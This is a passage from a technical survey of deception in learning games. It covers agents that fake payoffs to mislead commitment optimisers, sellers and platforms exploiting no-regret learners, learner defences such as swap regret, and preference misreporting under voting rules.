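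Such behaviour usually fits no set of payoffs, however, and a learner might notice. An agent that maximises an expected payoff divides the learner's possible strategies into regions with straight boundaries and gives one response throughout each region. It cannot single out one strategy for special treatment. Birmpas and colleagues' main result is that a table of false payoffs can induce all the same outcomes anyway. In their construction, the agent picks a group of its other responses and sets the false payoff for each of them to the learner's payoff with its sign reversed. It gives any response outside the group a false payoff so low that it would never choose that response. The false payoff for j, when the learner plays y, is

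−u(y, k) + α · (u(x, j) − u(y, j))

where k is the response in the group that is worst for the learner when it plays x, and α is a positive number that depends on the game. With these payoffs the agent prefers j to k only when the bracket is positive, which means only against strategies that give the learner less than x does. The learner therefore cannot improve on x and still get the response j. The hard part of the proof is choosing α and the group so that the learner cannot do better by provoking a response from the group either.

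In the two-target game, x is the even split, j is an attack on A and k is an attack on B. With α = 2, the formulas give payoffs of 1 − c for attacking A and c for attacking B, the same as those of an attacker that values both targets at 1.

To find its best lie, the agent finds, for each of its responses, the strategy x that gives it the highest true payoff while leaving the learner at least M. Each search is a linear program, so the whole calculation takes time polynomial in the size of the game. In the example, if the attacker attacks A, the defender gets −(1 − c), which is at least −1/2 when c is at least 1/2, so the attacker can get at most 1. If the attacker attacks B, the defender gets −c, so c can be at most 1/2 and the attacker gets at most 1/2. The best lie therefore earns 1, as in the table.

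When the attacker claims equal values, however, the defender loses 1/2 whichever target is attacked, so it has no reason to prefer an attack on A to one on B, which is worth only 1/2 to the attacker. Birmpas and colleagues solve this by having the agent give up a tiny amount of its payoff to make the desired outcome the learner's only best choice. For example, an attacker that acts as though A were worth 1.02 gets 0.99, and the defender now strictly prefers an attack on A. They prove that the agent can make its loss as small as it likes, provided that the learner has a single best action against each of the agent's responses. Without that condition, the agent can lose its whole payoff. In one of their games, the best outcome the agent can induce is worth 1 to it, but no outcome that it can make the learner's only best choice is worth more than 0.

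A lie can multiply the agent's payoff by an arbitrarily large factor. One example amounts to a seller who offers to split a surplus of 1 with a buyer who could gain 0.01 by going elsewhere. An honest buyer accepts any offer of at least 0.01, so the seller keeps 0.99. A buyer who rejects every offer below 0.99 gets 0.99 instead of 0.01.

### Lies that make learning worthless, and lies that help

The defender in the two-target game ends up with a patrol it could have chosen without learning anything. Gan, Guo and colleagues prove that this is typical of security games, in which a defender spreads a limited number of guards over any number of targets. The attacker always has an optimal lie that leads the defender to its maximin strategy. If that strategy covers every target some of the time but no target all of the time, every optimal lie has this effect. One of those lies is to claim that the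 game is zero-sum, meaning that each target is worth as much to the attacker as the defender would lose there.

The result relies on a defining feature of these games, that the attacker always wants an attack to succeed and the defender always wants it to fail. In other games, the agent's favorite outcome may give the learner much more than its maximin value. Gan, Xu and colleagues give an example in which the lie helps both players. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. An honest agent defects whatever the learner does, so the learner commits to defecting and both get −2. If the agent instead behaves as though it valued joint cooperation at 1, the learner commits to cooperating and both get −1.

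The agent in that example must keep cooperating, although it could now get 0 by defecting. Gan, Guo and colleagues rule out such a switch partly because it would alert the learner. Deception that works by changing behaviour over time needs a different model, as Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*.

### Committing to a policy instead of a strategy

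The learner is vulnerable because it always plays the best commitment against whatever it has learned. Gan, Xu and colleagues let it commit to a policy instead. For each type the learner might identify, the policy specifies the strategy the learner will play and the response it will steer the agent towards if the agent is indifferent. The agent sees the policy and then chooses a type to imitate from a finite list. Both sides know the list and how common each type is.

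Their example has two conservation areas and two equally common types of poacher. The defender patrols one area at a time and gets 1 for catching a poacher in area 1, 0.99 for catching one in area 2, and −1 for missing one. Both types lose 1 if caught. Type A gains 3 from an unpatrolled area 1 and 1/3 from an unpatrolled area 2, while type B gains 1 from either.

Against an honest type A, the defender patrols area 1 three-quarters of the time, which gives the defender 1/2 and the poacher 0. Against type B, the defender splits its time evenly and gets 0. A type A poacher who imitates type B gets (3 − 1)/2 = 1 by hunting in area 1, so the defender sees only type B behaviour and averages 0 instead of the 1/4 it would average if type A were honest.

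The defender can fix this by keeping both patrols but leaning very slightly towards area 1 after identifying type B. A poacher who behaves like type B then hunts in area 2. This change lowers the defender's payoff against a real type B by 0.005. A type A poacher imitating type B would also have to hunt in area 2, where it would average −1/3, so it prefers to be honest and get 0. (The paper prints −1 instead of −1/3, but its payoffs give −1/3, and the conclusion is the same.) The defender averages 0.2475, compared with at most 0 if it played a single patrol against both types.

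The same method works in the two-target game if the only possible attackers are one that values A at 2 and one that values the targets equally. If the attacker appears to value the targets equally, the defender covers B slightly less, so that the attacker must strike B. An attacker that prefers A would then get about 1/2 by pretending otherwise, less than the 2/3 it gets by being honest, and the defender loses almost nothing.

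It works less well if A might be worth anything between 1 and 2, because the attacker would then act as though A were worth 1.02 and get 0.99. The defender could cover A more heavily in response, but an attacker that really did value A at 1.02 would then move to B, and the defender would lose more than 0.505 on average instead of 0.495. Covering A more heavily when it seems to be worth 1.5 raises the loss from 0.4 to more than 0.6. The more types there are, the more of them the defender has to discourage the attacker from imitating, and discouraging each imitation increases its loss against attackers that really are of that type.

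#### How hard the best policy is to find

The best commitment against a known type is easy to compute, but the best policy is hard even to approximate. Gan, Xu and colleagues prove that, with n types and the learner's payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no efficient algorithm can guarantee the learner much more than 1/n of what the best policy would earn, unless P = NP. This holds even if the agent has only three possible responses, and whether or not the learner requires a menu that gives every type an incentive to report honestly. The learner can already guarantee a 1/n share by finding the best policy against each single type and using the most profitable of these.

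The proof turns a network into a game in which each node is a type of agent. If two nodes are linked, the payoffs prevent the learner from getting the response it wants from both types. Finding the best policy therefore means finding the largest set of nodes with no links among them, which is NP-hard. In one version of the game, the learner earns something only from agents that lie, so a menu that made every agent honest would earn it nothing. If the number of types is small and fixed, computing the best policy is manageable.

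Randomising over the menu also helps. Another example has three equally common types of poacher, one of which values two areas equally. If the defender always steers that type to the same area, one of the other two types gains by imitating it, and which one depends on the area. The defender then averages at most 1/3. If the defender instead flips a coin to choose the area, neither gains by imitating it, and the defender averages 2/3. The best randomised menu that gives no type a reason to lie is also the solution of a linear program, so a computer can find it quickly even for a long list of types.

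#### Policies for security games

Gan, Guo and colleagues find that security games are easier, because covering a target more always helps the defender there and hurts the attacker. To compare policies when the defender doesn't know how common each type is, they divide the defender's payoff against each type by what the defender would have earned had that type been honest, and score the policy by its lowest ratio. They don't compare worst payoffs because a zero-sum attacker holds every policy to the maximin value or less, so the naive policy of trusting every report would already be the best possible. They first have to shift the payoffs so that none is negative, which makes the score depend partly on the size of the shift. For instance, adding 1 to the defender's payoffs in the two-target game gives the naive policy a score of (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75.

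Their algorithm tests whether a policy can reach a given score, then tries higher or lower scores until it finds the best. It sorts the types from the most to the least profitable for the defender and deals with them in that order. For each type, it covers each target just enough to meet two requirements:

- an attack there leaves the defender with the required share of its honest payoff;
- no earlier type would gain by imitating this one.

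The policy never covers a target more than the defender would against an honest attacker of that type, and it makes honesty the best choice for every attacker.

The algorithm needs a finite list of types. For an infinite or unknown list, Gan, Guo and colleagues suggest playing the usual best commitment but choosing at random among the targets between which the attacker claims to be indifferent. A softmax rule gives higher probability to targets the defender would rather see attacked. This doesn't change an honest attacker's payoff, because it really is indifferent, but a lying attacker can no longer count on striking the target it wants. In the two-target game, an attacker that claimed equal values would strike each target half the time and get 0.75. That is less than 1 but still more than the 2/3 it gets by being honest, so the rule reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it.

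On randomly generated games, trusting every report reduced the defender's payoff only slightly. When the attacker could also imitate the zero-sum type, the best policy did much better than this naive one and sometimes recovered nearly all of the payoff the defender would get from an honest attacker. The softmax policies usually fell in between. Gan, Xu and colleagues also found that in random games a trusting learner usually did almost as well as it would have with honest agents, though the harm grew with the number of types. In many random games, a lie happens to suit the learner. The harm from deception in practice therefore seems to depend on whether the agent has a useful type to imitate, and a defender facing a real adversary should probably assume that it does.

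### An agent that must learn how to mislead

An agent has to know the learner's payoffs to calculate its best lie, because M depends on them. But *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that keeping those payoffs secret protects the learner only weakly. The agent in that paper starts out knowing nothing about the learner's payoffs. It can submit false payoffs as often as it likes and check whether a particular outcome is one the learner would then choose.

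In the two-target game, the attacker can learn what it needs to report even if it doesn't know how much the defender loses at each target. It claims that A is worth v times as much as B, and varies v. The defender prefers to steer the attack to A when v is higher than the ratio of its loss at A to its loss at B, and to B when v is lower. The attacker finds this ratio by repeatedly halving the range of v in which the switch must lie. Claiming that ratio makes the game look zero-sum.

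In larger games the agent begins by claiming that one of its responses is always best, which leads the learner to play its favourite action against that response. The agent then searches for claims that leave the learner indifferent between two outcomes. These claims don't reveal the learner's actual payoffs, but they tell the agent enough to build a substitute payoff table that leads to the same best lie. The number of claims it needs grows polynomially with the size of the game. A learner that tries to discover an agent's responses by experiment may need exponentially many trials in the worst case, so secrecy about payoffs protects the agent better than it protects the learner.

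The method requires a learner that responds optimally to every claim without noticing that they all come from one party. This is plausible on an online platform where a user can open many accounts. The agent must also be able to specify the outcome it wants to test. If several outcomes are equally good for the learner and the learner picks one itself, the result does not directly carry over.

### Giving the agent reasons to respond truthfully

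*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions* (2025) observes that the efficient methods for learning a follower's payoffs assume a follower that ignores later rounds, so they don't settle whether a leader can learn from one that plans ahead. The answer depends largely on which side is more patient. In Chen and colleagues' model, the follower is patient enough to spend many rounds exploring before it profits. They contrast this with the reverse case, which Haghtalab and colleagues studied in 2022, where a patient leader can induce an impatient follower to respond truthfully.

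*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies that reverse case with a learner that initially knows neither side's reward function. In each round the agent draws a new private type, the learner announces a menu, the agent reports a type, and both sides act. The learner sees the report and its own reward, but not the agent's type, action or reward. The agent knows everything, including the learner's algorithm, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ below 1.

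Their learner waits before it uses what the agent tells it. A false report costs the agent something at once, because it gets an entry from the menu that suits it less well, and pays off only when the learner changes later menus in response. Suppose a lie can raise the agent's payoff by at most g in every round after the learner acts on it. If the learner acts D rounds later, the lie is worth at most

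g · γᴰ / (1 − γ)

today. With γ = 0.9 and no delay beyond the next round, that could be as much as 9g. With a delay of 66 rounds it is less than 0.01g, so the agent lies only when the lie costs it almost nothing. With γ = 0.99 the learner would need to wait 917 rounds to reduce the temptation as far, and against an agent that did not discount the future at all, no wait would be long enough.

The delay makes the reports almost honest, but the learner still has to infer payoffs from them. Shifting or scaling all of a type's rewards doesn't change its choices, so the learner only has to find the direction of each type's reward vector. It offers menus that divide the possible directions into sectors, uses the reports to identify which sector the agent's type falls in, and divides that sector again. It then matches the measurements that belong to the same type. When the learner later chooses menus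 for profit, it leaves a safety margin so that honesty remains the agent's best choice even if the estimates are slightly wrong.

Wu, Zhong and Yang compare the learner's earnings with what it would have earned from the best menu if it had known all the payoffs and the agent had considered only the current round. Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The benchmark assumes the agent picks whichever entry suits it best, so it may be lower than what the learner would earn if agents told the truth.

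Another approach is to limit how far the agent can distort what the learner sees. In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026), the follower has a fixed budget for manipulating the leader's observations. It knows a private number that affects both players' costs, and it knows the rule the leader uses to estimate that number. The paper proves a lower bound on the leader's loss for a given budget, and shows that a simple learning rule does about as well as any rule can if the follower is approximately rational. It also gives an example in which the manipulation reduces the leader's loss because it happens to correct part of a bias in the leader's own estimates.

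## Exploiting a learner that trusts past behaviour

An agent that claims false payoffs has to keep acting as though they were true, but an agent that is free to change its behaviour can lead a learner to expect one thing and then do another. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of a pool shark, who plays badly until somebody agrees to play for money and then plays well. The learner in their model records how often the agent has taken each action and chooses whatever would have done best against that record, without trying to infer the agent's goal.

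### Scores and regret

Suppose an agent and a learner play the same game for T rounds, and the agent knows both players' payoffs and the learner's rule for choosing actions. After each round, the learner can work out what each of its actions would have earned against the agent's latest move. An action's score is the running total of these amounts.

The simplest rule is always to play the action with the highest score. This rule goes by several names, including follow-the-leader and empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It is the best possible rule if the agent draws every move at random from the frequencies seen so far. A more cautious rule, multiplicative weights, plays action b with probability

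P(b) = exp(η · score of b) / (the same exponential summed over all the learner's actions)

This is the softmax rule again, with scores in place of values and a learning rate η in place of α.

Researchers judge such rules by their regret:

regret = (highest score after T rounds) − (what the learner actually earned)

Whatever the agent does, a no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. With N actions, a well-tuned learner can keep its regret to the order of √(T log N). For 3 actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 100, or 0.01 a round.

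Many standard no-regret rules, including multiplicative weights, are also what *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) calls mean-based. A mean-based learner almost never plays an action whose score is far below the highest. An agent that knows the scores can therefore predict what the learner will do next.

### The deception bonus

Ahmadi and colleagues define non-deceptive play as following a fixed mixed strategy that everybody knows. Randomising is not deceptive in this sense, because the learner knows the odds. The best non-deceptive strategy is then the Stackelberg commitment, and the deception bonus is

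(the most the agent can earn from any sequence of T actions) − T · (its Stackelberg value)

In one of their games, the agent and the learner each choose heads or tails. If the choices match, the learner gains 1 and the agent loses 1. If they differ, the reverse happens. The learner can also pass, which gives the agent nothing and the learner a tiny positive amount. If the agent announces a mixture that favours heads, the learner plays heads and the agent loses on average. If it announces an even mixture, the learner passes. The agent's best honest value is therefore 0.

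Now let the agent alternate tails and heads against an ERM learner that breaks ties in favour of heads.

| Round | Scores of heads, tails, pass | Learner plays | Agent plays | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | heads | tails | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1, tiny | tails | heads | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, tiny | pass | tails | 0 |
| 4 | −1, 1, tiny | tails | heads | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0, tiny | pass | tails | 0 |

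Rounds 2 and 3 repeat forever, so the agent earns about 1/2 a round. After every tails the record leans towards tails, so the learner bets on tails just as the agent switches to heads. The learner would have lost nothing by always passing, so its regret after T rounds is about T/2, and ERM is not a no-regret rule.

The agent gains much less from the same sequence against multiplicative weights. When tails leads by a little, this learner plays tails only slightly more often than heads. The agent's total gain is about ηT/3 when η is small, according to a new calculation from the same payoffs. With η = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, that is about 33 points, compared with about 5,000 against ERM.

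In the coin game the bonus grows in proportion to T, and adding a third action for the agent can make it arbitrarily large. Suppose this action gives the agent B and the learner −B if the learner passes, and gives both nothing otherwise. The agent plays tails, then heads, then the third action just as the learner passes for the first time. An honest agent could announce the third action only with a tiny probability, or the learner would never pass, so the honest agent's expected total stays close to zero however large B is. The bonus is zero in some other games, such as those where one action is best for the learner whatever the agent does, because no history will persuade the learner to play another.

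Collecting the bonus may take planning. In one game, an agent that always gives the best reply to the learner's next move earns 1 a round, while an agent that plays a worthless action every second round can earn an arbitrarily large amount in each of the other rounds. In another game, the agent has only five actions but must earn nothing for 12,900 rounds before the learner makes the one mistake the agent can profit from.

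#### Finding the best sequence

An ERM learner responds only to how often the agent has taken each action, not to the order. A computer can therefore find the agent's best sequence by working from smaller counts to larger ones, storing the most the agent could have earned by the time it reaches each combination of counts. With two actions and 100 rounds, it stores about 5,000 values instead of checking 2¹⁰⁰ sequences. The number of values grows roughly as the number of rounds raised to the power of the number of actions, so the method suits only small games.

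For a learner that remembers only the last m rounds, Ahmadi and colleagues divide the game into blocks of length m. The agent uses one block to shape what the learner remembers and the next to exploit it. In the best sequence of actions, either the odd or the even blocks must account for at least half the total payoff, so an agent that concentrates on the better set gets at least half the optimum. When m is very small and the number of rounds T is very large, the agent can do better by repeating the cycle of actions with the highest average payoff. Its total payoff then falls short of the optimum by an amount that doesn't depend on T.

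They also consider an agent that knows only a list of rules the learner might be using. For each rule, the agent works out the best sequence of actions for misleading the learner and then profiting. It then treats the choice among these sequences as a multi-armed bandit problem, trying them and favouring those that earn more. Over time it earns about half the reward it could have earned if it had known the rule. The method requires an action that gives neither side any reward and that the agent can use to clear the learner's memory.

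To see how large the bonus typically is, the researchers drew payoffs at random between −1 and 1 and ran 500 trials for each setting against ERM. The average bonus was consistently low when the two sides' payoffs were independent. It was much larger in zero-sum games, where it also rose with the number of actions. In both kinds of game it grew roughly in line with the number of rounds. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that deception helps the agent most in competitive settings, but this depends on the learner being as predictable as ERM. Against a no-regret learner, the agent can gain least in zero-sum games.

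### Exploiting a learner that has no regret

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an agent can always earn close to its Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner, without knowing which rule the learner uses. The agent plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best. Each round in which the learner responds differently then adds to the learner's regret, so such rounds must be few.

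Whether the agent can earn more depends on the game. In a zero-sum game it cannot, beyond an amount that becomes negligible per round, because whatever the agent gains above the game's value comes out of the learner's regret. But Deng and colleagues give the following game, in which the agent chooses a row and the learner a column. Each cell gives the agent's payoff and then the learner's. (They use a vanishingly small number where the table has 0.1.)

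| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The agent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. If the agent announces Bottom with probability above one half, the learner prefers Middle and the agent gets −2. If the probability is one half or less, no column gives the agent more than 0 on average, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

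Now suppose the agent plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500, against a learner that always plays the action with the highest score. During the first half the learner plays Left, whose score climbs to 50, while Right stays at 0 and Middle falls to −500. Once the agent switches, Left's score drops by 1 a round and reaches 0 after 50 rounds. Middle is the learner's best reply throughout the second half, but its score takes all 500 rounds to climb back to 0. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the agent earns 900, or 0.9 a round. The average approaches 1 as the payoff of 0.1 is reduced towards 0.

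The learner ends with a total of 0. Middle and Right also have final scores of 0, and Left has −450. The learner therefore has no regret, because regret compares its total only with what it would have earned by playing a single action throughout.

#### Swap regret

Swap regret is a stricter measure. For each action, it measures how much more some other action would have earned in the rounds where the learner played that action. In the example, the learner played Right 450 times, always against Bottom, and Middle would have earned 450 points in those rounds. The swap regret is 450, or nearly half a point per round of the game.

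Deng and colleagues prove that an agent can earn at most negligibly more than its Stackelberg value per round against a learner whose swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

1. Group the rounds by the action the learner played, and work out how often the agent made each move within each group.
2. If the learner has almost no swap regret, its action in each sizeable group is a best reply to the agent's mixture of moves in that group.
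3. The Stackelberg value is the most the agent can get from any mixture to which the learner gives a best reply. The agent therefore earned at most that value, on average, in every such group.

This explains why Deng and colleagues needed three columns. A learner with two actions can change its past choices only by replacing the first action with the second, the second with the first, or both. The ordinary no-regret condition limits the gain from each replacement, so it also limits the gain from doing both, which is the sum of the two.

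*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that this protection is also necessary. If a learning rule suffers swap regret R against some sequence, there is a game in which an agent earns R/2 more than its Stackelberg value against that rule. With N actions and T rounds, a known method keeps swap regret to the order of √(T N log N). This is √N times the usual bound on ordinary regret, or about three times for ten actions. A learner can therefore protect itself in these games while learning only modestly more slowly.

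### Selling to a buyer that learns

Braverman and colleagues study a seller (the agent) and a buyer (the learner) who chooses bids with a no-regret rule. They cite a study of Bing advertisers whose bids were mostly consistent with no-regret learning. In their example, the buyer's value for an item is redrawn each round. Half the time it is 1/4, and otherwise it is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1. The most a seller can earn with a fixed price is 1/4 a round on average, which prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all achieve.

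The seller instead offers two bids. A bid of 0 gets nothing, and a bid of 1 gets the item at a price of 0 in the first half of the game and 1 in the second. The buyer keeps separate scores for each of its possible values, with the following results.

- When its value is 1, the buyer always bids 1, since the price never exceeds the value.
- When its value is 1/2, it gains 1/2 a round in the first half and loses 1/2 a round in the second, so its score for bidding stays positive until the very end.
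- When its value is 1/4, it gains 1/4 a round and then loses 3/4 a round, so it stops bidding after two-thirds of the game.

The seller collects 1 in every round between T/2 and 2T/3, and in half of the rounds after that, for a total of T/3 instead of T/4. By offering more bids and timing the free periods carefully, it can earn nearly T/2, the items' full value to the buyer. This scheme works for any distribution of values. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues designed an auction that does this to several mean-based buyers at once in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023).

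The free items matter because they lure the buyer into a bid above its value. A buyer that never considers such bids is harder to exploit, but the seller can still do it. In the same example, the seller can accept only bids of 1/2 for the first third of the game and then accept 1/4 as well. A buyer with a value of 1 keeps paying 1/2 to the end, because the payoff from the first third keeps that bid's total ahead. The seller earns 7T/24, still more than T/4.

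Braverman and colleagues base their remedy on comparing the buyer's behaviour at different values. When its value is 1/2, the buyer ends with nothing. Had it copied its behaviour at value 1/4, and stopped after two-thirds of the game, it would have kept an average of 1/6 a round. They construct a rule with no regret relative to copying the behaviour at any lower value, and prove that the seller can do no better against this rule than charge the best fixed price.

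### Learners with something to hide

The buyer's changing value is a type, but here the learner, not the agent, has the private information. Mansour and colleagues generalise the problem to any game in which the learner draws a new private type each round. They give a simple game in which the agent gains in proportion to T even when the learner runs a separate no-swap-regret rule for each type.

To protect itself, the learner must consider whole plans, each of which lists one action for each type. Mansour and colleagues' measure, polytope swap regret, asks whether the learner would have gained by replacing some plans with others. A learner's behaviour can usually be described as several mixtures of plans, and the measure uses whichever gives the least regret. If this regret grows more slowly than T, the agent cannot beat its Stackelberg value by more than a negligible amount per round. *Strategizing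 against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024) generalises the measure to a chosen subset of plans. The full set grows exponentially with the number of types, and three actions and five types already give 243 plans. Mansour and colleagues conjecture that no method avoids this growth.

A learner is easier to exploit when its type never changes. Okumura (2026), in *Robust Learning with Private Information*, considers a firm (the learner) that uses a learning program to bid for advertisements on a platform (the agent). Suppose the firm values each advertisement at either 0.2 or 0.4. The platform sets a price of 0.3 for a while, and the program learns to bid high if the value is 0.4 and to stay out if it is 0.2, which reveals the value. The platform then charges 0.39 or 0.19 for the rest of the game, leaving the firm 0.01 a round. Okumura proves that every no-regret rule can be exploited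 this way, including rules with no swap regret. The guarantees for no-swap-regret rules assume that the agent either knows the learner's payoffs from the start or faces a newly drawn type every round, in which case discovering one type doesn't help it in later rounds.

Okumura's solution is a rule that tests whether the platform is reacting to the firm.

1. The program explores for a short time in a way that doesn't depend on the firm's value, and records the results as a baseline.
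2. It then learns in the usual way, while checking new results against the baseline.
3. If the results change in a way that suggests the platform is adapting, it stops trading permanently.

A platform that wants revenue must therefore behave from the start as though its prices were fixed. If its policy really is fixed, the program learns as fast as any rule can. If the platform adapts, each type of firm does at least as well in the long run as it would under the single set of terms that earns the platform most. The refusal to trade resembles the detector that protects a shallow receiver in the ultimatum game, but that detector has no such guarantee.

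### How hard it is to exploit a learner well

Deng and colleagues showed that exploiting a mean-based learner amounts to steering a point through a space divided into regions. The point's coordinates are the learner's scores, and the learner's action depends on which region the point is in. They left open how to compute the best route. Several later results show that, assuming P ≠ NP, no efficient method exists for games in general.

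- Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, against ERM, it is NP-hard to guarantee any constant fraction of the best possible total, or to come within T^α of it for any α between 0 and 1. This holds even in zero-sum games, although they leave open the case of zero-sum games with small whole-number payoffs.
- Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can avoid losing a fixed amount per round against multiplicative weights. They encode a travelling-salesman problem in the payoffs, so that a nearly optimal sequence would reveal a nearly shortest tour.
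- Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extend this, again unless P = NP, to every mean-based rule that abandons trailing actions quickly enough. The problem remains hard even if the agent may randomise in every round while its target is only the best sequence without randomisation.

Zero-sum games against a no-regret learner are easy by comparison. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that if an agent plays its best reply to the learner's current mixture in each round, its total payoff falls short of the best possible by at most the learner's regret. This is consistent with the result of Ahmadi and colleagues, because ERM's regret can grow in proportion to T, which makes the bound useless.

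A learner cannot rely on this hardness for protection. The proofs concern worst-case games and nearly optimal play, whereas the agent in the game with Top and Bottom needed only one well-timed switch. The loss per round that Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove unavoidable is at most 1/48, on payoffs between 0 and 1, so their theorem does not rule out efficient methods that come close to the best.

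### Unknown payoffs and noisy learners

The results so far assume that the agent knows the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) that without this knowledge the agent may not even reach its Stackelberg value. They give two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any method the agent uses, there is a no-regret learner against which it gets less than its Stackelberg value, by a fixed amount per round, in one of the two games.

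The theorem covers the worst case, because it lets the learner's rule depend on the agent's method. If the agent knows something about how the learner updates, it can estimate the payoffs from the learner's reactions. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar show this for a two-action learner that always moves towards higher payoffs, and for a common gradient-based rule whose step sizes the agent knows. The agent explores for a small part of the game, then plays the Stackelberg strategy for the estimated payoffs, with a safety margin for small errors.

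A prediction of the learner's behaviour can replace some of this exploration. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has a simulator of the learner or a forecast of its payoffs. Earlier work had shown that, against some mean-based learners, the number of interactions needed to find a good commitment grows exponentially with the agent's number of actions. In a large class of games, an agent with a sufficiently accurate simulator needs only a polynomial number. An agent that can't be sure its forecast is accurate generally cannot guarantee both a nearly Stackelberg result when the forecast is good and no regret of its own when the forecast is bad.

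Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, test whether errors in a learner's own scores protect it in zero-sum games by making it less predictable. Their example is a goalkeeper who leans towards the side that past penalties favour. A kicker who knows this rule can alternate between sides and profit from each adjustment, as the agent does in the coin game. If the goalkeeper settles on a mixture of dives that isn't the safest one, the kicker can also profit by shifting gradually towards the best reply to it.

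With noise, both methods can still earn a total of the order of √T over T rounds, the same as without it, if the learner's rate in round t is proportional to 1/√t, although each works only under certain conditions on the game and the noise. Noise limits the gain from alternating when errors accumulate over time and the learning rate falls more slowly than this, because the errors push the learner towards a single action and it then barely reacts to the agent's moves. In a zero-sum game the gain per round is small with or without noise, since a total of about √T over 10,000 rounds is of the order of 0.01 a round.

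### Is it deception?

Ahmadi and colleagues call this deception because they treat the learner as believing that the agent's past play predicts its future play, a belief the agent then makes false for its own benefit. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's behavioural test for belief supports this view. In the second half of the game with Top and Bottom, the learner plays Right, as it would if it expected the agent to keep mixing the two rows. If it had known the agent would play Bottom every time, it would have played Middle. The agent also played Top early on to bring this about. The learner's false belief is about the agent's future actions, not the agent's goals.

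The opposite answer starts from the fact that the agent has nothing to hide. If it published its payoffs and its entire schedule before the first round, an ERM learner would make the same choices, because the learner's rule ignores announcements. The pool shark, by contrast, would lose his customers if he disclosed his skill. Using a no-regret rule doesn't imply any prediction about the agent's moves, since the rule's guarantee holds for every possible sequence of them. The learner may also lose nothing, as in the game with Top and Bottom, where its total is 0 whether the agent switches halfway or honestly announces an even mixture of the two rows.

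The disagreement depends partly on who counts as the learner. If it is only the program, "exploitation" seems the better word, because no disclosure could change what the program does. But somebody chose the program, often because they expected conditions to stay roughly the same. A firm that uses such a program to bid holds a belief that a platform can make false, and it would probably switch the program off if the platform announced that the free period was bait.

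## People who misreport their preferences to a system that learns from them

When a system learns from several people and must choose one policy for all of them, each person may gain by misreporting their preferences. Here the people are the agents and the system is the learner. Suppose three people share a speaker and want its volume at 2, 4 and 9, and a program sets it to the mean of their requests. If they all report honestly, the volume is 5. If the third person asks for 21 instead, the mean becomes (2 + 4 + 21)/3 = 9, exactly what that person wants. The first person can then ask for −19, which brings the volume down to 2, and the third can respond by asking for more.

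Limiting requests stops the escalation, but people still misreport their preferences. If three people want 2, 4 and 9, and requests must lie between 0 and 10, the program records requests of 0, 2 and 10. The mean is then 4, and none of the three can bring it closer to what they want by changing only their own request.

If the program uses the median, it sets the volume to 4 and no one gains by making a false request. The third person can ask for 21 or 1,000 and the median stays at 4, while a request below 4 would lower the volume. The first person changes nothing by asking for less and raises the volume by asking for more than 4. The second already has the volume they want. The drawback is that the median does not reflect how far the other requests are from the middle one, so the volume would still be 4 if the third person wanted 90.

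### Why most rules reward false reports

The median works because each person has one favourite volume and likes the others less the further they are from it. Many choices have no such order. Suppose three people vote on which of three films to watch, with ties broken at random. The first votes for film A and the second for film B. The third values C at 0.5, B at 0.4 and A at 0.1. If the third person votes honestly for C, the result is a three-way tie worth 1/3 to them on average, but if they vote for B, B wins and they get 0.4.

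The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that this problem is general. If there are at least three possible outcomes and people may rank them in any order, any rule under which nobody ever gains from a false report either lets one person decide or excludes all but two of the outcomes in advance. A majority vote between two outcomes avoids the problem, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to rules that involve chance. If nobody can gain from a false report under such a rule, it must draw lots between rules in which one person chooses and rules with two possible outcomes.

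### When people's own actions are at stake

Gibbard's theorem covers people who care only about the final decision. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies people who also care about the actions that reveal their preferences. It extends cooperative IRL to a robot that serves several humans with different reward functions. The robot tries to maximise the sum of their rewards, while each human tries to maximise their own. In the simplest version, the humans act first, for their own benefit, and the robot watches them before acting for the whole group.

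A follow-up with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), writes each person's payoff as

β · (reward from the person's own actions) + (reward from what the robot then does)

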